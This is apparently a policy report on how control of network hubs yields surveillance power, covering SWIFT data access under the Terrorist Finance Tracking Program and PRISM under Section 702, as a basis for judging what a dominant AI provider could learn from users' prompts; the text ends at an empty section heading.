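# Surveillance through network hubs and what a dominant AI provider could learn from users' queries

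## How control of a network hub becomes a source of intelligence

Many international networks send most of their traffic through a few firms or facilities, which researchers call hubs. Banks in more than 200 countries exchange payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels. A handful of American companies carry a large share of the world's internet traffic. A government with authority over such a hub can collect information about people, firms and states far outside its territory. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), an article in *International Security*, is the standard account of this idea.

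Providers of advanced artificial intelligence may also be turning into hubs. A person or program uses an AI language model by sending it a prompt, which includes the question and any attached documents, data or code. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and providers usually measure use in tokens. An AI agent is a system in which a model works through a task in many steps, opening files and running programs as it goes. One instruction to an agent can set off hundreds of prompts, and these may contain whatever the agent has opened. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but the term usually means AI that can do practically all the intellectual work that people do. If one company or government project reached AGI well ahead of everyone else, other states and firms would have strong reasons to use it on their hardest problems,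 and whoever ran it would receive their prompts.

### Why traffic concentrates

How much traffic a spy can see from one point depends on the shape of the network. If each of 100 banks sends one message a day to every other bank, they send 9,900 messages a day in total. Connecting every pair of banks by a private line takes 4,950 lines, and a spy inside one bank sees only the 99 messages it sends and the 99 it receives, or 2 percent of the traffic. Connecting every bank to a central exchange instead, in a star network, takes only 100 lines, and a spy at the exchange can see all 9,900 messages. The gap widens as the network grows. With *n* banks, a spy inside one of them sees 2/*n* of the traffic, or 0.02 percent for 10,000 banks, while a spy at the exchange still sees all of it.

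How much the spy learns from a message depends on whether its content is readable. If the banks encrypt their messages and keep the keys to themselves, the exchange handles only scrambled content. But it still needs the address to deliver each message, so the spy can collect metadata, which is data about the message such as who sent it to whom, when, and how large it was. An AI provider, by contrast, is the recipient of the prompt, and its model ordinarily has to process the content to answer.

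Saving lines is one reason hubs form. Farrell and Newman take several others from research on large networks. Newcomers are slightly more likely to connect to members that already have many connections, a small bias that over time produces very unequal networks. Many services become more useful as more people use them. Well-connected members also come across more information, which gives others a reason to seek them out. Once a hub exists, a better product isn't enough to displace it, because many users must move at roughly the same time. Facebook kept its users despite rivals that intruded less on their privacy, because anyone who left alone would leave their friends behind.

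Most scholars of globalization had not expected this. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose work on interdependence shaped the field, thought that the world's networks would have several hubs and that imbalances would shrink as others filled the gaps. The internet seemed to be the strongest example for their view, because its designers gave it no center and let data take another route when one was blocked. But according to figures Farrell and Newman cite, about 300 cables carry 97 percent of internet traffic between continents, and much of the rest of the system runs through a small number of exchange points and data centers. They also repeat an estimate that 70 percent of the world's web traffic passes through Northern Virginia, but it comes from a local magazine and is too rough to rely on.

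### Two effects and two conditions

Farrell and Newman call the intelligence that a state gains from a hub the panopticon effect, after the prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed so that a few guards could watch all the inmates. Companies record transactions, searches and messages for their own business reasons, and the state can use these records without building a surveillance system itself. Farrell and Newman argue that this can yield far more than a state's own direct surveillance. A government can also learn about an adversary from the records of banks or firms that the adversary depends on.

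Control of a hub was a source of intelligence before computers existed. In the years before the First World War, Britain was the center of world trade, finance and insurance. The historian Harold James, quoted by Farrell and Newman, found that this gave British military planners a unique view of where strategic goods were going and how to interrupt them. A hub's records can also hold facts that no single user knows. *Network and Structural Power* (Drezner 2026) gives the example of Google inferring from people's searches that an epidemic has begun.

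The chokepoint effect is the power to cut others off from a hub or punish them for using it. A country that loses access to the hub loses its connection to everyone who uses it. This differs from a supplier's ordinary leverage over a customer, who can often find another supplier.

In Farrell and Newman's account, a state gains either power from a hub only if it has legal or physical control over the hub, which only the United States, the European Union, increasingly China and very few others have. It must also have domestic institutions that can use this control. A government may be unable to do so because it lacks the legal power to compel a firm or because its own privacy rules stand in the way.

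These conditions explain why a state can use a hub for surveillance or exclusion without being able to do both. In bank messaging the United States could do both, as long as the Europeans cooperated. On the internet it could read a great deal, but it had few legal tools for making technology companies exclude a foreign country, and successive administrations thought that an open internet served American interests anyway. SWIFT was based in the European Union, but the EU used it much less because its powers over finance were scattered among institutions and member states. European privacy law also limits what internet companies may collect and keep, which leaves European governments less data to request.

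Farrell and Newman call their two case histories, of bank messaging and the internet, a "plausibility probe", which is a suitably modest label. Both cases concern mainly one country, and Farrell and Newman chose the sectors for their importance to security. The histories are good evidence that the mechanism works but poor evidence of how often it works, because researchers are unlikely to write a case study of a hub whose owner tried to exploit it and got nothing.

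### What the critics say

The theory is now popular enough to be overused. Drezner (2020) complains in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, the introduction to a volume of responses, that public commentary now treats almost everything as a weapon. Fears that China would exploit its place in medical supply chains during the COVID-19 pandemic proved exaggerated. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Europe found other gas suppliers, at some cost, while Russia could not find other buyers for all of its gas, although American, European and Russian officials had all believed that pipelines gave Russia a lasting hold over Europe. Farrell and Newman had allowed for such failures by excluding markets such as oil, where buyers can choose among many sellers and no single point of control exists. The pipeline case also concerns only the power to cut off supply. A gas pipeline carries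 very little information, so its failure as a weapon is almost no evidence for or against the panopticon effect.

*Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) faults Farrell and Newman for treating a target's response as a product of its place in the network and ignoring its internal politics. This is a gap in a theory of coercion, because coercion succeeds only if the target gives in, whereas a state can read a target's messages without any decision by the target.

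A more serious objection is that users leave a hub when its owner abuses it. Farrell and Newman accept that states stay in a network only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, add that even a small rival can greatly reduce a dominant power's leverage. A state that controls 95 percent of a vital service can dictate terms because its customers have almost no alternative. At 85 percent, they have a workable one, and the state loses most of its leverage. Russia built up its own payment system and links to Chinese ones after 2014, and Clayton and colleagues think this helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 hurt less than expected.

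The example of the 100 banks suggests that when users leave a hub, its operator can lose leverage faster than it loses sight of their traffic. Suppose that 15 banks move to a rival exchange, and that messages between customers of the two exchanges pass through both. The old exchange loses only the messages that the 15 send to one another, which are 210 of the 9,900, so its operator still sees 98 percent of the traffic. If half the banks leave, the operator still sees about 75 percent. These figures assume that traffic is spread evenly among the banks. In practice, the users who leave first may well be the ones with most to hide, so the missing 2 percent could be the part that an intelligence service wanted most. The result also doesn't carry over to AI, because each prompt passes between a user and the provider, not between two users, so a provider that loses 15 percent of its use loses 15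 percent of its prompts.

Leaving a hub is also hard. In a formal model, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, show that the economies of scale and specialization that make a shared network worth joining also make its alternatives poor substitutes. According to *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), hub owners resist their customers' attempts to diversify because their power depends on those customers' lack of choice. Owners can also keep users by credibly promising restraint, and Clayton and colleagues argue that a dominant power may gain by binding itself in this way. Drezner's 2026 paper finds that the United States is doing the opposite and warns that it is using up its advantage. Yet the paper also reports that the move away from the dollar remains marginal after two decades of growing financial coercion, and that others are still becoming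 dependent on American technology.

Secrecy should make the panopticon effect last longer than the chokepoint effect. A bank that loses access to a payment network knows it the same day, but a bank whose messages are read by a foreign agency may never find out. Governments, however, sometimes act on suspicion alone. American officials feared that Beijing could force ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to hand over users' data. TikTok said it would never do so. By the summer of 2020, as Drezner recounts, President Trump had announced a plan to ban the app unless an American company bought it. Secrecy therefore protects a hub's owner less from a rival state, which knows what it would do in the owner's place, than from users who have no reason to suspect surveillance.

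The remaining objection is that Farrell and Newman mostly assume a state with jurisdiction over a firm can get what it wants from the firm. Gjesvik (2022), in *Private infrastructure in weaponized interdependence*, tested this assumption on the cables under the Atlantic, using industry records, conferences and 28 interviews with insiders, independent experts and officials. Telephone companies, many of them state-owned until recently and still close to their governments, built most of the cables around the turn of the millennium. They needed landing sites near big cities, and governments could attach conditions to the landing licenses. One interviewee recalled that for two or three months after a cable was completed, the builders "had to look away while the equipment was installed".

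Almost no one laid new cables across the Atlantic for the next decade. When construction resumed, companies such as Google and Facebook were paying for it, mainly to connect their own data centers. They had more money and more choice of route, and since the leaks by the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden in 2013 they had staked their reputations on limiting cooperation with surveillance. They encrypted more traffic and published reports on government demands. Gjesvik concludes that states must now bargain with the network's owners and face more publicity and stricter judicial oversight when they exploit it.

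This is a good correction, though it weakens the panopticon effect less than it may seem to. Gjesvik notes that American internet companies must still comply with surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The new cables land in more countries than the old ones did, but a few American corporations now control them. Encryption between data centers protects traffic from a spy who taps the cable, but not from a legal order to the company that holds the keys. Only end-to-end encryption, in which the users alone hold the keys, keeps content from the company too. The owners' resistance has therefore made legal orders more important than cable taps, and a government with jurisdiction over the company is in a strong position to enforce them.

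### Three routes to a hub's data

A government can obtain a hub's data in at least three ways, which differ in what the company knows and in what the government can reach.

A government can order the company that runs a network hub to hand over records it already holds. The US Treasury did this when it subpoenaed SWIFT after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Such an order can reveal past activity, but only as far back as the company's records go, so a company that deletes its records early has less to hand over.

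A government can also order a provider to keep delivering the communications of chosen targets as they come in. The best-known case is PRISM, the program through which American internet companies passed foreigners' data to the National Security Agency. A provider under such an order knows about the surveillance, though usually not what the agency concludes from the data, and it can contest the order in court if the law allows it.

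The third way is to own the company that runs the hub. Farrell and Newman's theory barely covers this, since it starts from a state's authority over hubs that private actors built for their own purposes. An owner needs no court order and can shape the product itself. A state that secretly owns a supplier can also spy on customers who chose it because it was in a neutral country. Many governments bought cipher machines from the Swiss firm Crypto AG for that reason, while American and West German intelligence secretly owned it. The ownership had to be secret because, as Drezner observes, governments are warier of joining a network that a foreign state runs than one that private firms have built. If a state openly owns a hub, the users it most wants to watch may never sign up.

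## Bank messages: United States access to SWIFT data

SWIFT carries the messages in which banks ask one another to move money, but it doesn't move the money itself. When a company in Hamburg pays a supplier in Jakarta, its bank sends a payment instruction through SWIFT's network, often by way of a third bank where both banks hold accounts. The banks then adjust the balances they keep with one another. The instruction gives the names and account numbers of the payer and payee, the amount and the date, so that the receiving bank can credit the right account. According to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), investigators also get addresses and bank branches from these messages, and occasionally bills of lading, which list the goods in a shipment.

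Until the end of 2009, SWIFT stored its messages on two identical servers, one in Europe and one in the United States, so that either could take over if the other failed. The message for a payment from Hamburg to Jakarta was therefore also stored in the United States, even if no American person or bank was involved, and American authorities could demand it by legal order.

### From secret subpoenas to an international agreement

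Shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury began the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP). Its sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control, served administrative subpoenas on SWIFT's operating center in the United States for records stored there. An agency can issue these subpoenas without first going to a judge. SWIFT says in its own account, *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*, that the center has to comply.

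The program stayed secret for almost five years. Headlines in SourceWatch's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program* show that the New York Times and the Los Angeles Times disclosed it in June 2006, although the government had asked newspapers not to. According to Route Fifty's *Treasury tracks terror financing* (2006), Treasury Secretary John Snow told reporters that terrorists might have heard that investigators were following the money but "didn't know we were using the Swift information".

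Treasury was still sending European investigators tens of thousands of leads 15 years after the program was disclosed, which suggests that secrecy wasn't essential. People who need to send money to another continent have few alternatives to a bank, and many people who finance terrorism are probably careless or don't expect anyone to look for them. The leads can't show how many others switched to cash or couriers. Treasury treats a search that finds nothing as a possible sign that the target avoids the formal financial system.

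The disclosure started a legal dispute in Europe. SWIFT is a Belgian company, and EU law restricts the export of personal data to countries without adequate protection. Belgium's data protection commission concluded in September 2006 that SWIFT had broken Belgian privacy law. After the EU's data protection supervisor issued an opinion on the European Central Bank's role, the European Parliament passed a resolution demanding more openness (International Commission of Jurists, *EU Parliament demands greater transparency in data exchange with the US*). SWIFT could not obey both the US and the EU for long. The US Treasury eased the conflict by giving the EU written undertakings on how it would use the data. It published them in *Publication of U.S./EU Exchange of Letters and Terrorist Finance Tracking Program Representations* (2007). In December 2008, the Belgian commission found that SWIFT complied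 with Belgian law, according to Swift's *Information about Compliance*.

By then SWIFT was rebuilding its network. On January 1, 2010, it split its storage into a European zone and an American one. After the split, the messages of EU banks would normally stay in data centers in the Netherlands and Switzerland, according to *How the US and Europe quietly share data to prevent terrorist attacks*, an article in The Hill by Adam Klein, then chairman of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency. Subpoenas to the American center no longer reached those messages.

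The United States now needed Europe's consent. EU governments approved an interim agreement on November 30, 2009, one day before the Lisbon Treaty gave the European Parliament a veto over such agreements. The agreement, set out in a decision of the Council of the European Union (2009), was to apply provisionally from February 1, 2010. Parliament's leaders objected that the governments were bypassing them and, according to Greens/EFA's *EU-US bank data transfers* (2010), asked for a suspension. Parliament rejected the agreement in February. According to Parltrack's *EU/USA agreement*, the governments notified the United States on February 22 that it no longer applied. For most of the first seven months of 2010, the US Treasury had no legal way to obtain messages that SWIFT stored only in Europe.

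The two sides signed a revised agreement in Brussels on June 28, as CVCE's *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (2013) records, and it took effect on August 1. Parliament had won two main concessions. Europol, the EU's police agency, could block transfers, according to Agence Europe's *Commission welcomes transatlantic cooperation in terrorist finance tracking*. The United States also promised to help the EU build its own system so that Europeans could analyze European data in Europe, a goal the European Commission (2010) set out in its proposal.

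This episode fits well with Farrell and Newman's account, in which a state needs legal or physical control of a hub. When SWIFT moved the data, Treasury could no longer order SWIFT to hand it over and had to bargain. But European governments also wanted the search results, so they used their new leverage to set conditions and left the panopticon effect largely in place.

### From a monthly request to a lead

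Treasury asks for European data once a month. Each request covers four weeks of messages and specifies types of message and geographic regions. It doesn't give SWIFT a list of suspects. Treasury sends Europol a copy with documents on current terrorist threats, on average 136 pages in all. Europol takes about two days to check that the request is as narrow as possible. Once Europol approves, SWIFT has to deliver the data.

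The amount of data Treasury receives is secret. Treasury argues that detailed figures would help terrorists work out which message types and regions to avoid. It says it takes only 17 percent of SWIFT's message types, but a few types may carry most of the payments. The agreement excludes data from the Single Euro Payments Area, the scheme for euro transfers within Europe, and both SWIFT and Europol confirm that Treasury has received none.

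Treasury keeps the messages on a system with no connection to any other database. The software won't run a search until an analyst enters the evidence that links the target to terrorism or its financing. It also aborts searches that could return more than 10,000 leads. Overseers watch the searches as they happen or check them within one working day. SWIFT employs several of them, and the European Commission appoints one, who works at Treasury in Washington and can stop a search. Foreign officials rarely have this power on the operator's own premises in intelligence work, and the arrangement is one of the few precedents for outside oversight of a single AGI project.

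The agreement also forbids data mining, so analysts must start from a person or account they already suspect and may not search the whole collection for suspicious patterns. This rules out much of what makes a hub's records special, which is that they can reveal patterns across many users, such as the early signs of an epidemic in Google searches. The TFTP therefore shows little about what a state could learn by analyzing all of a hub's records instead of looking up suspects in them.

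If a search finds something useful, the analyst writes a lead, which summarizes one financial transaction. Managers must approve its release. The receiving police force or intelligence service may use the lead only to find other evidence, and may not present it directly in a criminal trial. Reports to Europol identify the TFTP as their source, but Treasury's reports to individual foreign agencies have generally omitted it. Someone arrested after a report that omits the source may never learn that the case began with a bank message.

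### How well the safeguards work

Europol has never refused a request. Treasury says this is because it has adopted most of Europol's suggestions, and its requests did change over time. After an evaluation covering 2019 and 2020, Treasury recommended adding three countries or territories because of racially and ethnically motivated extremism, and removing three others and two message types that had produced little. But Europol receives almost half of all the program's leads, so it has little reason to limit the data used to produce them. Europol's own data protection supervisors complained in 2011 that the first requests were too abstract to check properly and that Treasury had supplied some of the justification only orally. The documents have since grown longer and more specific. Even so, a check that has never blocked a request in more than a decade is weak evidence of control, and the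 Commission itself warns that Europol must keep its checking separate from its cooperation with the Americans.

Of the 29,807 searches Treasury ran between December 2018 and November 2021, the overseers queried 697, mostly as routine audits, and stopped or blocked 114, 0.4 percent of the total. About half of the 114 had search terms that were too broad, a misspelled name, or two transposed digits in an account number. In the other 56 or so, the target was too far removed from any link to terrorism.

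The overseers stopped only 22 of these searches before the analyst received any results. They blocked the other 92 later, when they reviewed the logs. By then the analyst could already have seen the messages, although Treasury says nobody used the information or passed it on. The overseers also screen requests from Europe. Of the 508 that arrived in this period, 44 lacked enough evidence of a link to terrorism for Treasury to process them.

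The retention limits are strict for some messages and vague for others. Within five years of receiving a message, Treasury must delete it unless a search has retrieved it, and its system has done so automatically since 2018. Treasury has missed the limit at least once. In September 2020 it discovered that it still had raw data from April 2015, which it should have deleted nearly five months earlier. Staff had copied the files, with auditors present, while moving the database to new storage. Analysts could not search the files, and Treasury deleted them within a week.

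Treasury may keep a message that an analyst has opened for as long as an investigation needs it, with no fixed limit. Analysts open most messages for only a few seconds before deciding that they are useless, but even these count as extracted data, so the five-year limit does not apply to them. The EU's reviewers received no assurance that Treasury ever deletes them, and in the three years under review Treasury identified no extracted data that it needed to delete. A person whom an analyst wrongly looked up therefore has weaker protection than one whose messages no analyst opened. Treasury was developing software that would return unused messages to the pool that the five-year limit covers.

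The joint reviews are the main public evidence on all of this, but they have limits. For the sixth review, an EU team of two Commission officials and two data protection experts signed non-disclosure agreements, looked at the classified files behind two of the 33 monthly requests and examined 20 searches in detail, some with information withheld. They found no violations. But if one search in a hundred had been improper, a random sample of 20 would have contained no improper searches about four times out of five. The reviewers could show that the system was not failing on a large scale, but they had to rely on the overseers to detect less frequent violations.

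Private citizens can do little to fill the gap. A European can ask, through a national data protection authority, whether Treasury has respected their rights under the agreement, but not whether it holds their messages. Treasury received no such request during the three years. Almost nobody can know that they have something to ask about, so the lack of requests is little evidence that people are satisfied.

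### The National Security Agency's reported access

The agreement governs how SWIFT's data reach Treasury, but other American agencies may have ways of obtaining the same messages without going through Treasury. In September 2013 news organizations reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the National Security Agency (NSA) was doing so. *Der Spiegel* described several methods, including reading the SWIFT traffic that banks sent to their printers. In October Parliament passed a resolution calling for the agreement to be suspended. Jan Philipp Albrecht, a Green member, said in Greens/EFA's *NSA/SWIFT scandal* that the revelations "make a mockery" of the agreement. The resolution was not binding (Maguire, 2013, *Suspend EU-US Bank Data Transfer Say MEPs, Response To NSA Snooping*). The Commission held formal consultations with Washington, received assurances and kept the agreement.

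Those assurances may not cover the whole US government. In the Commission's 2022 summary, Treasury states that no department or agency of the US government has collected payment messages from SWIFT in the European Union since August 2010, except under the agreement. But in its written answer, which the Commission published with the summary, Treasury states this only about itself. The difference could be careless drafting, or Treasury may have said more in the meetings. The dispute was about the NSA, however, so a statement about Treasury alone doesn't settle it.

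Even the broader version of the assurance covers only messages that an agency takes from SWIFT in the EU. An agency could instead take them from a bank, or from one of the firms that connect banks to the network. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published what appeared to be NSA files about a break-in at EastNets, a Dubai company that provides such connections for banks in the Middle East. EastNets denied the break-in. If the files were genuine, the NSA could have read those banks' messages without contradicting either version.

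The public evidence for NSA access consists of leaked documents and reporting on them. This is good evidence that the agency was interested in SWIFT, but how much it collected remains uncertain. The joint reviews can't settle the question because Europe's overseers and reviewers examine the logs of Treasury's system, which wouldn't record a copy that the NSA obtained elsewhere.

### What the searches achieved

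At the sixth review the two sides agreed to hold the next one at the beginning of 2024, but they appear to have published no report of it, so the latest available figures end in November 2021. There were 29,807 searches in the last review period, or 828 a month, down from 1,115 a month in the period before. The pandemic explains part of the fall. In the months of 2020 when Treasury's staff had to work from home, there were 54 percent fewer searches than in 2019. Requests from EU countries and agencies, meanwhile, rose from 2.5 a month in the agreement's first half-year to 14 a month in the latest period.

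Treasury answered the Europeans' requests from that period with 47,845 leads and sent another 10,884 without being asked. The total since 2010 is about 154,000. Each lead describes a single transaction, so one request can produce many. The 47,845 leads came from 262 requests, or about 180 each, and another 202 requests produced none. Officials don't always agree on the totals. Klein says European authorities received more than 80,000 leads from 2016 to 2018, while the Commission's figure, reported by Agence Europe, is 70,991.

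Officials' strongest argument for the program is its speed. Klein writes that after the 2011 attacks in Norway, SWIFT data helped investigators identify within hours how the attacker had moved his money. The same information led Finnish police to a person with similar goals, whom they arrested before he could attack. Spanish investigators used the data to find supporters of a network that sent money to the Islamic State in Syria through banks and remittance firms. The Commission also credits the program with helping investigations after attacks in Stockholm, Barcelona and Turku. In the US Treasury's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program Fact Sheet* (2019), American officials say the program has saved lives.

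It's hard to tell how much of this investigators could have achieved without SWIFT data. The European Commission (2013) and Treasury published a joint report on the data's value, but the information in it came from Treasury, Europol and EU governments, which all use the data. Treasury says it can't trace what happens to its leads in court cases. In the latest period Europol passed on feedback about significant leads from only 15 of the 262 successful requests. Many of the others may have been useful, since police forces rarely report back, but nobody has published a count of cases that succeeded because of the data. Klein's board, which is at least independent of Treasury, spent three years on its review and concluded that the program has significant value and protects privacy appropriately. It also recommended better written guidance for analysts and more privacy staff. Judging by the individual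 cases, the searches have probably helped in serious investigations, perhaps decisively in a few, but those cases don't support any estimate of how many attacks the program has prevented.

Critics object to the bulk transfer, however carefully Treasury runs its searches, because almost all of the messages concern people whom nobody suspects of anything. Treasury and the Commission answer that analysts see only a small fraction of the data and that nobody looks at the rest. The two sides disagree about whether the harm occurs when a foreign government acquires a searchable copy of the messages or only when a person reads them. If acquiring the copy is enough, the TFTP affects nearly everyone who has sent money abroad through the banks and regions concerned, rather than the few people whose messages are read.

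Investigators have good reason to want old messages about people who were not yet suspects. An attacker who was unknown to the police last year will have left payments in last year's records, and a system that saved only known suspects' messages would have missed them. That is a reason for someone to keep the records, but it needn't be Treasury. SWIFT or a European agency could store them, run approved searches and send Washington only the results.

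The choice matters because whoever holds the data could later use them for other purposes. The agreement limits searches to terrorism, but the United States has widened what it counts as terrorism. According to the US Treasury (2026), the Trump administration began to designate drug cartels as terrorist organizations in January 2025. In July 2026, according to AML Intelligence (2026), Treasury said that it was using some of its counterterrorism tools against far-left groups and charities in the United States that it accuses of supporting political terrorism. Neither change shows that analysts now search SWIFT data for such targets. The agreement has its own definition of terrorism, based on what people do and intend, and the overseers can block a search that doesn't meet it. If Treasury ignored the overseers, however, Europe could stop new deliveries but could not take back the five years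 of messages already in Washington.

Searching the data in Europe would remove that risk, and the EU has considered doing so since 2010. Its home affairs commissioner concluded in 2013 that a European system "would be expensive and demanding on resources", and Klein says that the plan never reached the design stage. As long as Treasury paid for the system and shared the results, European governments had little reason to build another. They may now be reconsidering. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2025)148* (2025), which accompany its internal security strategy, include a commitment to explore whether an EU-wide system for tracking terrorist financing is feasible. By February 2026 the European Commission (2026) had named it the EU Financial Data Retrieval System and was planning for it to cover cryptocurrencies and online payments as well.

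## Internet platforms: PRISM and Section 702

PRISM is the part of the Section 702 surveillance program that collects communications from American internet companies. An intelligence agency first picks a foreigner abroad, and the company then hands over that person's communications. The US Treasury, by contrast, receives SWIFT messages in bulk and then searches them for suspects. Section 702, added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008, let the government demand the companies' help without a separate court order for each target. It lapsed in June 2026, but collection continues under orders that were in force when it lapsed.

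Section 702 grew out of a secret program of surveillance inside the United States, which President George W. Bush ordered after the attacks of September 11, 2001, without asking Congress. In August 2007 Congress authorized such surveillance for six months with the Protect America Act, and in 2008 it passed Section 702 as a longer-lasting replacement. This history comes from the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB).

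### The disclosures of 2013

In June 2013 the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* published NSA slides about PRISM that Edward Snowden had leaked. The slides listed nine providers (Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook, PalTalk, YouTube, Skype, AOL and Apple) and the date collection began from each, ranging from September 2007 to October 2012. The NSA could get emails, chats, photos, stored files and internet calls from these companies. PBS later described PRISM as reaching nearly every major American technology company.

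The same leak exposed a separate program that collected domestic phone records in bulk. PCLOB, which reported on the two programs separately in 2014, distinguished the phone program, which collected metadata about the calls of people who were not suspected of anything, from Section 702, which gave the government the content of messages but only when the target was a foreigner.

The companies mainly disputed the slides' description of collection "directly from the servers" of the providers. Google, Facebook, Apple and others denied giving any government direct access to their servers, and some said they had never heard of PRISM. Google said it used secure file transfer or hand delivery to provide the data the law required. These denials were probably true, but a company can hand over a great deal of data without giving direct access to its servers, and the companies had no reason to know the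 name PRISM, which was the NSA's own name for the source. The method of delivery matters for oversight because a company that sends the data itself knows which accounts the government wants and can object to an order. It couldn't do either if the agency took the data directly from its servers.

The program gained a reputation in Europe for being larger than it was. In 2015 an Advocate General, who advises the EU's highest court, wrote that PRISM gave the NSA "unrestricted access to mass data" stored in the United States. A white paper from the Future of Privacy Forum (2015) rejected this and defended the program as a lawful response to changing technology. The white paper has the better case on access, because the NSA must name an account before it receives anything from it. But the program is not necessarily small, because the law doesn't limit how many accounts the NSA can name.

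Section 702 also covers "upstream" collection from the internet's main cables. The Heritage Foundation's *Maintaining America's Ability to Collect Foreign Intelligence* explains that upstream collection relies on the large carriers that run these cables, such as AT&T and Verizon, rather than on the company that provides the target's email. Equipment on the cable filters passing traffic for the target's address. Upstream collection could once pick up messages that mentioned the address even if the target neither sent nor received them. The NSA stopped this in 2017, and Congress banned it in 2024.

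According to an October 2011 opinion of the surveillance court, declassified in 2013, the NSA collected more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702. About 91 percent came from internet companies through PRISM and about 9 percent from the cables. The cable collection caused more legal trouble because its filters sometimes captured a bundle of messages when only one involved the target. In this way the NSA acquired tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. The court held that the rules for handling these bundles violated the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, and the NSA had to tighten them.

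The companies' share has probably grown since 2011, because the encryption they added after Snowden's leaks hides much more of the traffic on the cables.

### From a certification to a search

Collection begins with a yearly certification. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence tell the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works mostly in secret, what kinds of intelligence they want. The four current categories are foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, drug trafficking. With each certification, the government submits rules for choosing targets and for keeping, sharing and searching what it collects. The judges examine these rules and the agencies' record of following them, but they don't see or approve a list of targets.

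The court sometimes refuses to approve a certification. In February 2025 it turned down the drug certification because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not reflect the stricter standard for information about Americans. It approved a rewritten version in April, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

An analyst can then choose a target, which can be a person, a group or an organization. The target must not be an American citizen or permanent resident, must appear to be outside the United States, and must be likely to possess, receive or communicate intelligence in one of the approved categories. The analyst doesn't need to suspect the target of a crime or of working for a foreign power. The statute's definition of foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power that bears on American foreign policy, and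 a diplomat qualifies as a target by doing ordinary diplomatic work.

Next the analyst finds a selector, such as an email address or phone number that the target uses, and writes down the facts that justify collecting from it. A selector has to belong to a person or group, so the analyst can't ask a company for every message that contains the word "uranium".

The company, meanwhile, has received a directive from the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence ordering it to assist. The directive need not name the targets, because the agencies can send new selectors throughout the year without returning to the court. The company hands over messages to and from each selected account. What it can supply depends on what it stores and can read. As *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) notes, Apple lists photos, email and device backups among the things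 a surveillance court order can require. By contrast, when a grand jury subpoenaed the messaging service Signal in a criminal case, Signal could provide only the dates when the account was created and last connected.

The NSA receives everything collected through PRISM and passes parts of it to the CIA and the FBI. The FBI gets unprocessed data only on targets relevant to its own open national security investigations, about 3 percent of the total in 2025. The National Counterterrorism Center has access to the terrorism data. The NSA normally keeps unprocessed PRISM messages for up to five years after the certification expires.

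Analysts can then search the stored messages by name, address or other terms. They need a specific, factual reason to expect that a search will find foreign intelligence, and they must design it to retrieve little else. A search collects no new messages, but it can return those of someone who was never a target. If a German engineer wrote to a targeted official three years ago, an analyst who becomes interested in the engineer today may find those messages in the database.

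Justice Department lawyers review every NSA targeting decision. Between June 2021 and November 2024, the agency's compliance rate never fell below 99.82 percent. The rate compares the number of known errors in a period, including late paperwork, with the average number of selectors in use. With 300,000 selectors, a rate of 99.82 percent would mean about 540 errors. These results are good for a program of this size, and they make large-scale disregard of the targeting rules unlikely. But the compliance rate doesn't measure whether the rules are strict enough, and they allow a great deal of surveillance of foreigners.

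### Why a company cannot simply refuse

In 2007 the government served directives on Yahoo under the Protect America Act. Yahoo refused to comply, arguing that warrantless surveillance violated its customers' rights under the Fourth Amendment. The surveillance court ruled against it in April 2008. According to court papers released in 2014, while Yahoo still refused to comply, the government asked the court to fine it at least $250,000 a day and to double the amount every week. After 12 weeks the total would have exceeded $7 billion, roughly Yahoo's annual revenue.

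Yahoo began handing over data in May and lost its appeal in August. The appeals court let Yahoo argue on behalf of its customers, who didn't know about the surveillance and couldn't sue. But it held that surveillance of this kind needs no warrant and that the government's safeguards were reasonable. Yahoo could not tell the public about any of this, and its name did not become public until 2013, so for five years it got no credit from its users for resisting.

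The procedure is much the same today. A company can challenge a directive before the surveillance court, and the government can ask the court to enforce it. A company that disobeys the court's order is in contempt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). A company that complies gets protection from lawsuits by its customers. Few companies therefore have much reason to fight a directive unless they expect to win.

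One company, whose name is still secret, did win. In 2022 the surveillance court ruled that the company did not have to help because it did not meet the law's definition of an electronic communication service provider. The definition covered phone companies, email and messaging services, remote computing services, and other communication services with access to people's messages. The government appealed and lost again in 2023.

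Congress then changed the definition in the April 2024 law that renewed Section 702. The law added any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications. It also added "custodians" to the employees and agents whom the government can compel. Homes, restaurants, hotels and other public accommodations, and community facilities are exempt. The *New York Times* reported that the provider in the 2022 case ran a data center, but the new wording goes well beyond data centers. Read literally, it could apply to a landlord or a repair firm with access to an office's servers. It is also relevant to whether AI companies are covered.

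The Justice Department promised Congress that it would use the new clause only for the type of company involved in the 2022 case, and it has told PCLOB's staff that it is keeping the promise. The public can't check this because the type of company is classified, and a future Attorney General could drop the promise without asking Congress. The two cases together suggest that a company's victory in court may not last. Yahoo lost its constitutional challenge, and Congress can't easily change the Constitution. When the later provider won on the wording of a statute, Congress rewrote the statute within two years.

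### The scale and value of the collection

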